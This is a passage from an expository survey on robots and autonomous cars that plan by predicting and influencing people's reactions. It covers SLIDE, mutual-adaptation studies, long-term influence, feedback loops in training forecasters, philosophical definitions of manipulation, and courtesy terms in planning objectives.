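None of these runs had a collision. The sudden drop to zero comes from the robot's safety limit, which allows a 2 percent risk of getting too close. If the robot estimates a 5 percent chance that the driver will not switch, trying to persuade the driver would exceed the limit, so the robot gives way. It tried to persuade drivers only when it estimated that they were almost certain to yield, and that estimate was wrong for the less willing drivers.

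Those drivers were not truly stubborn either, because under the model's equations they have a new chance to switch at each step. A driver with a 30 percent chance per step would switch within five steps about 83 percent of the time. He and colleagues did not test a driver who never switches.

### Influence only while a safe way out remains

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, a method that lets a robot influence people only while it could still avoid a collision if they did not react as hoped. The method was tested on two simulated arms, one for a robot and one for a person, reaching for two mugs and two bottles on a table. Neither knew the other's goal. The simulated person preferred to take a different type of object from the robot, so if the robot clearly reached for a bottle, the person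 would switch to a mug.

SLIDE starts with a plan-conditioned prediction that includes several possible responses. It keeps every response whose probability is above a threshold and works out the range of actions these responses cover, $\mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)$. Then it assumes that the person will take the worst action in that range. Let $g(x)$ be positive when the arms collide, and let $l(x)$ be zero or negative when the robot has reached an object. The value of a state is

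$$V(x) = \max\Big\{ g(x),\; \min\big\{\, l(x),\; \min_{u_R}\; \max_{u_H \in \mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)} V(x') \big\} \Big\}$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A collision makes the value positive, whatever else happens. Otherwise, the value is zero or negative if the robot has reached an object or has an action that keeps a safe route to one open, even if the person takes the worst action in the range. The state also includes the robot's belief about the person, so the robot can plan for how its uncertainty will change.

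This lets the robot use its influence on the person without relying on it completely. If the person will probably switch to a mug but might still go for the bottle, the robot can reach for the bottle only while it can still get out of the way.

Pandya and colleagues compared SLIDE with four other controllers over 1,000 trials each.

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
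| No safety method | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety filter | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Person may do anything physically possible | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Person's predicted range ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 24 percent faster than the version whose predictions ignored the robot's plan. Its collision rate was slightly higher, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. In one run, the version that ignored the robot's plan waited for the person to move away, while SLIDE reached straight for a bottle and the person switched to a mug.

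Some of the gain may have come from better forecasts in general. Conditioning on the robot's plan narrowed the range of actions the robot had to guard against by about 40 percent when the person was not changing their mind, but by only 5 to 8 percent around the moments when they did. The method also does not strictly guarantee that the arms won't collide, because it uses a neural network to approximate the value function. An exact solution would take too much computation. The arms still collided in 19 of the 1,000 trials.

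When the researchers replaced the simulated person with one who never switched objects, the collision rate hardly changed, at 1.8 percent. In one example, the robot tried to make the person switch, then backed off after a few steps and took a different bottle. With a person who always went for the robot's apparent target, collisions doubled to 3.8 percent. That behaviour was sometimes outside the range the robot had prepared for. Backing off was also easy because the table held four objects, whereas a car near the end of an on-ramp may have only one lane to join.

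### When people do not react as the model predicts

All these planners need a reasonably accurate model of people's reactions. In a driving-simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear function of the two cars' states could capture how drivers accelerated around an autonomous car. But drivers responded significantly differently depending on whether the car yielded, did not yield, or responded to them. A model fitted to people's reactions to cautious cars may therefore be wrong for a car that starts to use those reactions.

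Tests on natural driving have been less encouraging. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a driver model copied from an existing interaction-aware planner, with a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning, as in the 2016 study. The model predicted the right manoeuvre in only 40 percent of cases, and it did not carry out manoeuvres the way human drivers do. The ten drivers in the 2016 study could still move in the intended direction because each test was designed to produce one particular reaction. On a real road, the planner also has to detect when that reaction is unlikely.

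A driver who does not notice the robot may react too late. Suppose a robot car merges 10 metres ahead of a driver who is travelling 5 metres per second faster. If the driver brakes immediately, as the best-response model assumes, 1.25 metres per second squared is enough to avoid a collision. A driver who waits half a second needs to brake at 1.7, and one who waits one and a half seconds needs to brake at 5, which is an emergency stop. If the driver has not braked after two seconds, the cars collide. The robot can reduce this risk by first probing whether the driver is paying attention, but the probe also needs a safe margin. Sadigh reports that during the probing experiments, the simulated robot's ordinary reward did not always prevent it from coming dangerously close to the other car, or even colliding with it.

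A stubborn driver notices the robot but refuses to make room, like the slow driver who forced Fisac and colleagues' short-horizon robot to brake abruptly. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates a robot that updates its estimate of how aggressive each driver is during the merge. When it accelerated to test one aggressive driver, the driver sped up half a second later to close the gap. The robot then gave up on that gap and merged ahead of a more conservative driver further back. When all the drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could merge.

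## How people and robots adapt over repeated encounters

People respond to a robot partly based on what they expect it to do next, and they revise that expectation over repeated encounters. A driver who speeds up to close a gap may be stubborn by nature, or may be reacting to earlier encounters with the robot. Most of the planners in the previous section treat people's responses as fixed, so they assume that a merge of a given tightness always produces the same braking. A response model that fits the first encounter well can therefore become inaccurate in later ones.

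The merging game from earlier shows how this can happen. In that game, the driver does better by yielding if they think the robot's chance of going, $q$, is above about 21 percent. Suppose the robot always backs off at the last moment if the driver doesn't brake. A driver who has never met it starts with $q$ at 50 percent, and yields. On three later occasions the driver is distracted and fails to brake, and each time the robot backs off. If the driver's first guess counts for as much as two past encounters, one where the robot went and one where it backed off, $q$ falls to a third, then a quarter, then a fifth. That is below 21 percent, so from then on the driver goes first, while the robot's model still predicts that they will yield. A robot that influences people only while it has a safe way out, as SLIDE does, is vulnerable to this because drivers can learn that it will back off.

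### Influence that wears off

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people learn in this way. Its simulated robot car used the leader-follower model and was rewarded for slowing the human driver down without a collision. Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and another 45 watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, and earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions.

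The online participants passed the robot more often at the end than at the start. The increase was significant on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at the start. The ten people at the wheel got further in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings. The reported test implies a large average gain of about 1.1 standard deviations, though its 30 comparisons came from only ten people.

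These ten had practised without the robot until they reached expert scores, so they were not just learning the controls. The study had no other kind of car for comparison, so they may still have been learning to get around any car that blocks the way. They also had an unusually strong reason to learn, because this robot's objective was to hold them up.

### Estimating how willing a person is to adapt

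A robot can allow for such changes by estimating how readily a particular person changes their behaviour. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and the robot HERB carrying a table out of a room. The job goes better if HERB faces the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view of the doorway. The person doesn't know this and prefers to turn the table the other way. If the two try to turn it in opposite directions, the table does not move.

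In their model, the person remembers only the last $k$ steps and uses them to infer which way the robot is trying to turn the table. At the next step, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability $\alpha$, called adaptability, and otherwise keeps to their own. The robot does not know $\alpha$, so it keeps a belief over five possible values and updates it by Bayes' rule. The table below shows these updates for a robot that starts by treating all five values as equally likely, leaving out the model's small allowance for random actions.

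| After a disagreement, the person | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance of switching next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not yet responded | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Switches at once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 75% |

Suppose that leaving with HERB facing the door is worth 10, leaving the other way is worth 8, and every wasted step reduces the value of what follows by a tenth. If the robot gives way now, it gets 8. If it holds out for one more step, it gets 10 if the person switches, and otherwise gives way a step later for 7.2. With $p$ as the chance of switching, holding out is better when

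$$10p + 7.2(1-p) > 8, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 29\%$$

The robot therefore holds out at first, when $p$ is 50 percent, and gives way after the person insists, when $p$ has fallen to 25 percent. Holding out also lets the robot learn from the person's reaction how adaptable they are. The full planner compares longer sequences of this kind and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

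The length of the memory, $k$, matters. In a pilot with 30 people, the researchers set $k$ to 1, and in 23 percent of cases the person and the robot kept swapping directions. When someone returned to their original choice, the robot took this as the person adapting to the robot's previous move. The researchers set $k$ to 3 in the main study.

### Performance, trust and what people learn from a robot that gives way

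The main study had 69 online participants, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. Nikolaidis and colleagues kept only people who initially preferred the worse direction. Of the 23 who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 13 ended up turning the table the better way, compared with 6 of the 23 whose robot learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to follow it to finish.

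People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that never gave way, though the result only just reached significance ($p = 0.048$) and satisfaction did not differ significantly. Its ratings were also no worse than those of the preference-learning robot, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, covers the same study and reports that one participant called the robot that never gave way "stubborn", while some people who had held out against the adaptive robot felt that it had understood them.

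*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) found that the same approach worked when people steered a robot arm with a joystick. The arm began by moving straight ahead between two bottles to test whether the person would follow it to the one it ranked higher. Teams did better with this arm than with one that only followed, and people trusted the two about equally. An arm that ignored the person reached the better bottle every time, but people trusted it less. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025), the robot's estimate of the person's stubbornness can change during the task. The robot leads unless the person wants a conflicting path and that estimate passes a threshold. Twenty people gave feedback, but the researchers showed the performance gain in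 simulation.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa expected that people who had seen the robot give way would trust it more and so be more willing to follow it next time. They tested this with 43 people who did the table task in two parts. Those who kept to their own way in the first part came to trust the robot more, but they also became more confident that their own way worked, and only 13 percent of them switched to the robot's way in the second part.

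Another 58 people carried the table and then met the robot in a simulated hallway, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had refused to adapt to the robot when carrying the table, 79 percent refused again in the hallway. One explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Only half of those who had adapted in the table task did so in the hallway, and some of the others said they were already on the correct side for walking. Some people may be less willing to adapt in any task, though behaviour in the table task explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the hallway. But the comments suggest that some people had learned from the first task that the robot would give way if they waited. The model does not cover this, because it treats $\alpha$ as a fixed trait that the robot can discover but not change.

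### Learning how a strategy changes

Instead of specifying how people adapt, a robot can learn it from experience. In the method of Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, the other agent has a hidden strategy $z^i$ during encounter $i$. The strategy stays the same until the encounter ends and then changes in a way that depends on what happened, $\tau^i$:

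$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

Nobody tells the robot what the strategies are. One neural network, the encoder, turns the record of the last encounter into a few numbers that stand for the next strategy. Another, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict what will happen to the robot in the next encounter and what reward it will get. Training the two together makes the numbers carry whatever helps to predict the other agent's next behaviour. The robot's own policy takes them as an input, and learns by trial and error to maximise its reward over all future encounters:

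$$\max \; \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^i \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, z^i)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's state at step $t$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later encounter counts relative to the one before it.

Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot car that has to slow traffic near roadworks. If it brakes sharply, the driver behind slows down the first time but overtakes the next time. Suppose sharp braking is worth 10 in the first encounter and 2 in every later one, while gentle braking is worth 6 every time. Sharp braking has the higher total only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 0.5. A robot that plans each encounter separately would always choose sharp braking.

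In the air hockey test, the opponent was another robot arm, which aimed away from wherever the learning robot had last blocked. The learning robot found ways of blocking that drew the next shot to where it could block best. It received no reward for influencing the opponent and did not know the opponent's reward. Xie and colleagues report that the method outperformed the alternatives in this test and in several simulated tasks. The opponent always followed the same rule for changing its aim, but a person might notice the pattern and use it against the robot.

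Successors include RILI (2022) and a 2023 method by Parekh and Losey. People can also change their minds during an encounter, which Xie and colleagues' model excludes. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues treat this as a change of goal. Their cooking robot tracks sets of past actions. If none of these sets fits any single recipe, the robot infers that the person has switched recipes and then works out which earlier steps are still useful.

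### Staying hard to predict

Sagheb and colleagues proposed keeping influence alive by making the robot harder to anticipate. The simplest way is to add random noise to its actions, and another is to reward it for following different trajectories from one encounter to the next. Their preferred version rewards the robot for keeping people unsure of its aims. If $b^{i+1}$ is the person's belief, at the next encounter, about whether the robot wants to avoid a collision, the robot maximises

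$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(b^{i+1})$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is highest when the person is most uncertain, and $\lambda$ sets how much the robot's objective rewards that uncertainty, whereas legible motion is meant to reduce it.

Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks for a tower, while a drone crossed their path 25 times with each of two controllers. With the leader-follower controller, the drone backed off whenever someone came within a fixed distance. With the unpredictable controller, that distance switched at random between a shorter and a longer one, and the drone spent significantly less time in reverse.

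The study gives only weak evidence that unpredictability was the reason. A drone that sometimes waits longer before backing off may spend less time in reverse even if people learn nothing. The fixed-distance drone reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, as would be expected if its influence was fading, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.09$).

A bluff also can't work indefinitely. In the merging game, the driver keeps yielding only while they think the robot has at least a 21 percent chance of going. If people's beliefs eventually match what the robot does, then to keep drivers yielding it would have to go at least that often against drivers who don't yield, and crash. A drone can vary how close it lets people come without hitting anyone, but a car at the end of a lane can't safely vary its behaviour as much.

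*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, a follow-up from 2025, goes further by predicting how people's way of adapting will itself change. It gives the person a current strategy $z$, such as driving defensively, and a set of rules $\phi$ for choosing the next one, such as slowing down whenever the robot merges. Both can change at each step:

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, \phi^t)$$

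The functions $g_s$ and $g_l$ describe short-term and long-term change. The robot keeps a belief over $z$ and $\phi$ and plans for how its actions will affect both. Xie and colleagues use the kind of method that results from holding $\phi$ constant and assuming that the robot will know all the hidden variables by the next step. The leader-follower planner is an even simpler case, which has no $\phi$ and assumes that the person already knows the robot's plan.

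In the follow-up's driving study, 20 people each met three versions of a robot car 60 times, half on a highway and half at an intersection. The car's task was again to slow them down. Drivers made less progress against the car with the full model than against the plain leader-follower car or one with added noise. The full-model car had fewer collisions than either at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway. People found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their driving more. So the full model preserved the robot's influence for at least 30 encounters in each setting, but the study does not show that drivers benefited. The method handles only one person so far, because each additional person adds hidden quantities for the robot to track.

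### From one driver to a whole street

Robot cars from the same fleet run the same software, so what a person learns from one car applies to all of them. Knowing that one human driver is timid, by contrast, is little help in predicting how the next will drive. People can also learn about robot cars by watching other people interact with them or hearing about their encounters. The habits of a whole town could therefore change even if few people meet any particular car twice.

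*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses a pedestrian and a car meeting at a crosswalk as a game. Each benefits from going first, but a collision is far worse for the pedestrian. Pedestrians hold back partly because a human driver might not stop. An autonomous car will be cautious, so pedestrians who know this can step out freely.

Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing immediately instead of waiting, and loses 1,000 if a car hits them. With $\rho$ as the chance that the car does not stop, stepping out is worthwhile if

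$$(1-\rho) - 1000\rho > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \rho < \tfrac{1}{1001}$$

Pedestrians wait if one human driver in a hundred fails to stop, but they step out in front of a robot car that always stops. They can do this with the very first robot car on the street if they can tell it apart from human-driven cars. Otherwise, robots would have to make up more than 90 percent of the traffic before the average risk was low enough for pedestrians to step out.

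Millard-Ball expects this to favour neighbourhoods designed around walking, but also to slow autonomous cars in cities, which could discourage people from using them. This delay differs from the freezing robot problem because the planner may correctly predict that people will step out. But no car can stop instantly, so a pedestrian still has to judge whether the car has enough distance to stop, and many people will wait out of habit or courtesy.

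The hallway study showed something similar on a small scale, since people who had seen the robot give way tended to stand their ground. Evidence from the street is less clear. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so the car looked empty. Pedestrians mostly interacted with the car smoothly, which suggests that an empty driver's seat does not by itself lead people to take advantage of the car. But these were first encounters, and Millard-Ball's prediction concerns people who have learned that the car will stop. A proper test would follow the same crossings as robotaxis became common and compare how people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars.

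Drivers, like pedestrians, could learn that a car always yields. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* suggests that this may lead people to drive aggressively around it, but its experiments tested cars that tried to slow people down, not cars that always yielded.

### Training on people who have already adapted

Developers record how people behave around their robots and train the next forecaster on the recordings. If people have adapted to the robots, the forecaster learns habits that the robots helped to create, and the robots' later behaviour may strengthen those habits.

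Suppose 10 percent of pedestrians step out in front of an approaching car. A robot that expects more people to step out slows down earlier, which makes stepping out safer, so more people do it. If each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.8 points to the habit, the share who step out after the next round of training is

$$s_{n+1} = 10 + 0.8\, s_n$$

The share rises from 10 percent to 18, then 24, and eventually settles at 50. At that point the forecast is exactly right, so testing it on new recordings would show no error. But the test could not show that pedestrians would have behaved differently around a robot with a different driving style.

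The loop can also work in the opposite direction. If assertive cars teach people to wait, the next forecaster predicts that people will wait, and the cars become more assertive. This direction is more dangerous because the forecast will be wrong for a visitor or a child who has not learned to wait. The same mismatch would arise if a company trained its forecaster in a city full of its robots and then used it in a city where nobody had encountered one.

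Even a perfect forecast of how today's pedestrians would respond to a plan goes out of date when their habits change, so interventional prediction does not solve this problem. Habits can change quickly. Sagheb and colleagues found that people yielded less to the robot by the end of a series of highway encounters, so they trained one simulated driver on people's first four encounters and another on the last four. A forecaster trained on all the encounters together would average over two kinds of behaviour and might describe neither well.

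Developers could reduce the problem by recording which version of the software each person met and how long robots had been operating in the area, so that the forecaster can use people's experience with robots as an input. They could also keep collecting data in places without robots. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method of revising safety margins in stages is another safeguard, but it relies on a limit on how much people react, and a limit measured over a few weeks may be too low for habits that take years to form.

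## When influence becomes pushy or manipulative

People object to pressure and trickery, not to influence alone, since any robot that shares space with them influences them somehow. For example, pedestrians may learn to wait for assertive cars and to step out in front of cautious ones.

Influence is pushy if it pressures someone who has little choice into accepting delay, effort or risk. It is manipulative if it works through a false belief or bypasses someone's judgement. Suppose a robot car squeezes in ahead of a driver, who brakes hard. The driver understands the situation and is right to brake, so the car is being pushy but not manipulative. If the car only moves as if to squeeze in, the driver brakes because of a false belief, and the car is being manipulative as well.

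### How philosophers define manipulation

Ordinary usage is looser than this. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three main kinds of theory: manipulation bypasses reason, it tricks people into something faulty (such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt), or it is pressure that falls short of coercion (such as nagging or peer pressure). Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, which covers the examples but doesn't explain what they have in common.

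Others doubt that a single definition is possible or necessary. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it is often more useful to find the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. Separating pressure from trickery follows this approach. The two need different remedies because a pushy robot should leave people more room, while a manipulative one should stop misleading them.

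The entry also distinguishes between manipulating a person and manipulating their situation. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man gives the officer a false belief, but he changes only the psychiatrist's options. Robot cars mostly influence people in the second way, by changing their options. A car that blocks two lanes removes two of a driver's choices without impairing the driver's judgement.

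### Four marks for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward. Engineers can test for this by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person. In a leader-follower planner, that path corresponds to the second term of the leader's derivative, which measures how much the robot gains from the driver's response.

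Intent, in this sense, requires only that the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. One definition that Carroll and colleagues cite has four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. These conditions are hard to check in a language model, because its model of the world is implicit. They are easier to check in a leader-follower car, which compares candidate merges, tracks the other car, calculates how hard its driver will brake, and chooses the merge with the highest reward. If the driver's braking increases that reward, all four conditions hold.

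Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion when the person is aware of it and assents, and coercion when the person is aware of it but doesn't assent. Forcing a driver to brake or crash fits their account of coercion better than their account of manipulation. "Pushy" covers such cases as well as milder pressure.

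Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so judging it requires choosing what to compare with. A driver might be worse off than on an empty road but better off than behind a stopped robot.

Later critics have questioned some of these marks. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) warn against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, because the target of a guilt trip may be fully aware of it. Influence can also be harmless even when it goes unnoticed. For example, the distracted people in Goyal and colleagues' corridor study may have responded to the robot's signals without thinking about them.

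Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) sets out Michael Klenk's indifference criterion, under which influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. The criterion can apply to a machine without intentions because engineers can examine what its method of influence is for. It distinguishes a legible movement, whose function is to inform, from a feint. But a leader-follower planner picks every merge for its effect on reward, so even a gentle merge that barely affects the driver might count as manipulative. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* raises this kind of objection to definitions that don't require intent, because they risk counting too much as manipulation.

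*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent based on what the designers wanted or on effects they could have foreseen, as the law does with negligence. In the 2016 driving study, the researchers wrote the driver's lane position into the robot's reward, so they intended to move the driver. The merge that came from optimizing efficiency alone falls under the second test, because the designer of a similar planner today could foresee it.

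### Judging six behaviours

| Behaviour | Is the person's belief true? | Burden on the person | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging ahead | Yes, if the robot really will go | Braking, with little choice | Pushy if the gap is small |
| Blocking two lanes | Yes | Fewer options and a lane change | Pushy |
| Backing up at a junction | Yes, if the robot then waits | None for the driver who goes first | Neither |
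| Inching forward to probe | Only if the robot will go when the driver yields | Braking and some risk | Pushy, and manipulative if the move is a pretence |
| Exaggerated legible arc | Yes | Usually none | Neither |
| Feint | No | Whatever the mistake costs | Manipulative |

A merging robot becomes manipulative if it bluffs, moving in a way meant to convince a driver that it will go regardless when it would in fact back off. The driver then yields because of a false belief. Keeping a safe way out, as SLIDE does, is not deceptive in itself, since careful human drivers keep one too. But a robot that is always ready to back off can seem fully committed only by misleading people, so engineers face a conflict between safety and honesty.

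*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason. A planner would come close to this if it relied on startling drivers with abrupt merges that left them time only for a reflex. If the reflex is merely a side effect of merging late, the problem is danger and pressure rather than manipulation.

The lane-blocking car did not need both lanes for its own journey. A police car that blocks two lanes ahead of a crash puts the same pressure on drivers, but for a reason most of them would accept. A robot's behaviour can therefore be pushy and still be justified.

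Whether a probe misleads people depends on what the robot would do next. A car that inches into a junction gives an accurate signal if it will turn when the other driver yields. Nudging towards someone's lane only to find out whether they are paying attention gives a false signal, because the car never meant to move over. The highway probes described earlier were close to this second case.

The legible arc leads people to a true belief and the feint leads them to a false one, but honest signalling doesn't make a plan considerate. For example, a car that makes it obvious from far away that it is going to cut in is both legible and pushy.

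Feints are sometimes acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one plausible view is that manipulation is presumed wrong, but that this presumption doesn't apply to things like trickery in games. A robot arm that feints in a competition for bottles may therefore be playing fairly. The exception doesn't cover feints aimed at a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, because the pedestrian hasn't agreed to play a game.

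### Do these planners use people as instruments?

The objection to planning through people's reactions can be set out in four premises:

- The planner predicts how a person's actions depend on the robot's motion.
- It chooses the motion that earns the robot the most reward, including what it gains through the person's actions.
- The person's interests enter the calculation only to predict what they will do.
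- To get people to serve your ends while giving their interests no weight is to use them as instruments.

If all four hold, the planner uses people as instruments. The first three are true of the leader-follower planner. It may have an exact model of how much a driver dislikes braking, but it uses that model only to predict how hard the driver will brake. Claudia Mills, whom the encyclopedia quotes, describes a manipulator as someone interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

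If the argument succeeds here, it shows that the planner disregards people, which can be wrong even without trickery. It does not show that every such planner is manipulative. Massimo Renzo, also discussed in the entry, argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly, but a driver who brakes for a car that really is merging responds well.

The last premise is also disputable. Someone who steps onto a crosswalk relies on drivers' wish not to hit anyone, and may give no thought to the time the drivers lose. Few people would say this pedestrian is using the drivers as instruments, perhaps because drivers accept the rule that gives pedestrians priority. The objection is stronger when a robot delays or endangers people and no rule they would accept allows it to.

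One reply is that a robot influences people even if its planner ignores this, as in the earlier merging example with the predict-then-plan car. Such a car can't choose the plan that makes people brake least. A robot that does less may also burden people more, for example by freezing in a doorway and holding up a whole corridor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that limits this reply. Passengers on a crowded subway train inevitably bump into one another, but that doesn't excuse Jones when he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will miss the interview. Similarly, designers can't justify whatever influence they find useful by pointing out that a robot inevitably influences traffic.

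But Jones could also use his knowledge of how the crowd moves to avoid bumping anyone. A planner needs a model of people's reactions whether it exploits people or spares them trouble. The objection is therefore to the third premise, which designers can change by giving people's interests some weight or by limiting what the robot may do to them.

### Limits a planner can apply

Carroll and colleagues suggest keeping a system from acting on an incentive by having it plan as though its actions had no effect on people. Predict-then-plan does this for all of a person's motion. A less drastic version still predicts the driver's response but holds it fixed when choosing the robot's plan, as at a Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example, this removes the leader's incentive to make the driver brake harder, which reduces the tightness of the merge from 4 to 2 and the driver's braking from 2 to 1 metres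 per second squared.

Designers can also limit the burden on the driver directly. Capping the driver's predicted braking at 1 metre per second squared produces the same merge. The cap reduces the robot's reward from 2.0 to 1.5 if the driver responds, but raises it from −4 to 0 if the driver doesn't brake at all.

SLIDE requires the planner to keep a safe way out, which reduces the danger when someone doesn't react as hoped. This requirement doesn't limit the inconvenience when they do, so the planner could still make people brake repeatedly.

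None of these limits prevents deception, because a feint may make the person brake very little. To prevent it, the robot could calculate what an observer would infer from its motion and reject plans that make its real intention seem less likely than before. This would rule out feints but allow an arc that makes the robot's intention clearer.

All these limits except plain predict-then-plan need a model of how people react or what they infer. If the model underestimates how hard a driver will brake, the robot will exceed its cap without having predicted that it would. But it can measure the braking afterwards and correct the model.

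### The courtesy term

A courtesy term is a penalty in the robot's planning objective for making another person worse off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) proposed one in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* after noticing that better planners had made selfish objectives more of a problem. Cars that could account for people's reactions when planning had started to cut people off.

Their robot minimises

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c\, C_{\text{court}}, \qquad C_{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_H(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

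$C_{\text{self}}$ covers the robot's own safety, speed, comfort and progress, and $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the robot's plan. The baseline $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation. The robot incurs a penalty, weighted by $\lambda_c$, for making the driver worse off than this baseline, but gets no reward for making them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with evidence from psychology that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

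"Courteous Autonomous Cars" tries three baselines, in which the robot is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or keeps doing what it was doing.

Suppose merging ahead saves the robot 4 seconds compared with merging behind, and costs the driver 2 seconds more. If both costs are measured in seconds and the courtesy term counts the full difference, going ahead changes the robot's total cost by

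$$-4 + 2\lambda_c$$

The robot goes ahead only if this is negative, so $\lambda_c$ must be below 2. At a weight of 1, a second of the driver's time counts as much as a second of the robot's, and the robot still goes first.

The baseline has dropped out of this comparison. It depends on the situation and not on the plan the robot is considering, so without the clip at zero, the planner subtracts the same amount from every plan:

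$$\lambda_c\big[C_H(\text{ahead}) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big] - \lambda_c\big[C_H(\text{behind}) - C_H^{\text{alt}}\big] = \lambda_c\big[C_H(\text{ahead}) - C_H(\text{behind})\big]$$

Subtracting a constant from the driver's cost does not change which plan has the lowest total cost, so an unclipped courtesy term is equivalent to giving weight to the driver's cost, much as social value orientation does. Sun and colleagues worry that adding the driver's cost would make the robot too conservative, because it would be penalized for costs it did not cause. Only the clip can make the courtesy term behave differently from adding that cost.

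To see how it does, suppose the driver loses 1 second if the robot merges behind and 3 seconds if it merges ahead.

| Driver's delay in the baseline | Courtesy cost of merging behind | Courtesy cost of merging ahead | Robot merges ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 | 3 | $\lambda_c < 2$ |
| 2 s | 0 | 1 | $\lambda_c < 4$ |
| 3 s | 0 | 0 | Always |

The baseline also matters if the designer uses it to set a limit. If the robot may not delay the driver by more than 2 seconds beyond the baseline, it can merge ahead when the baseline delay is 2 seconds but not when it is zero, however much time merging would save.

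Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what the driver is entitled to. In one of the paper's simulations, a driver wants to turn right as the robot approaches from the left. If the baseline is a robot that keeps going, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot is not penalized for going first. With either of the other baselines, the robot slows down and lets the driver turn. The robot also recalculates the baseline from the current situation every tenth of a second, so a delay it has already caused no longer counts against it.

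In simulated lane changes, a higher weight on courtesy made the robot leave a larger gap, so the driver braked less. When the driver started slightly faster, the courteous robot merged behind the driver. In a left turn, the selfish robot went immediately and forced the driver to brake, while the courteous one waited in the junction until the driver had passed.

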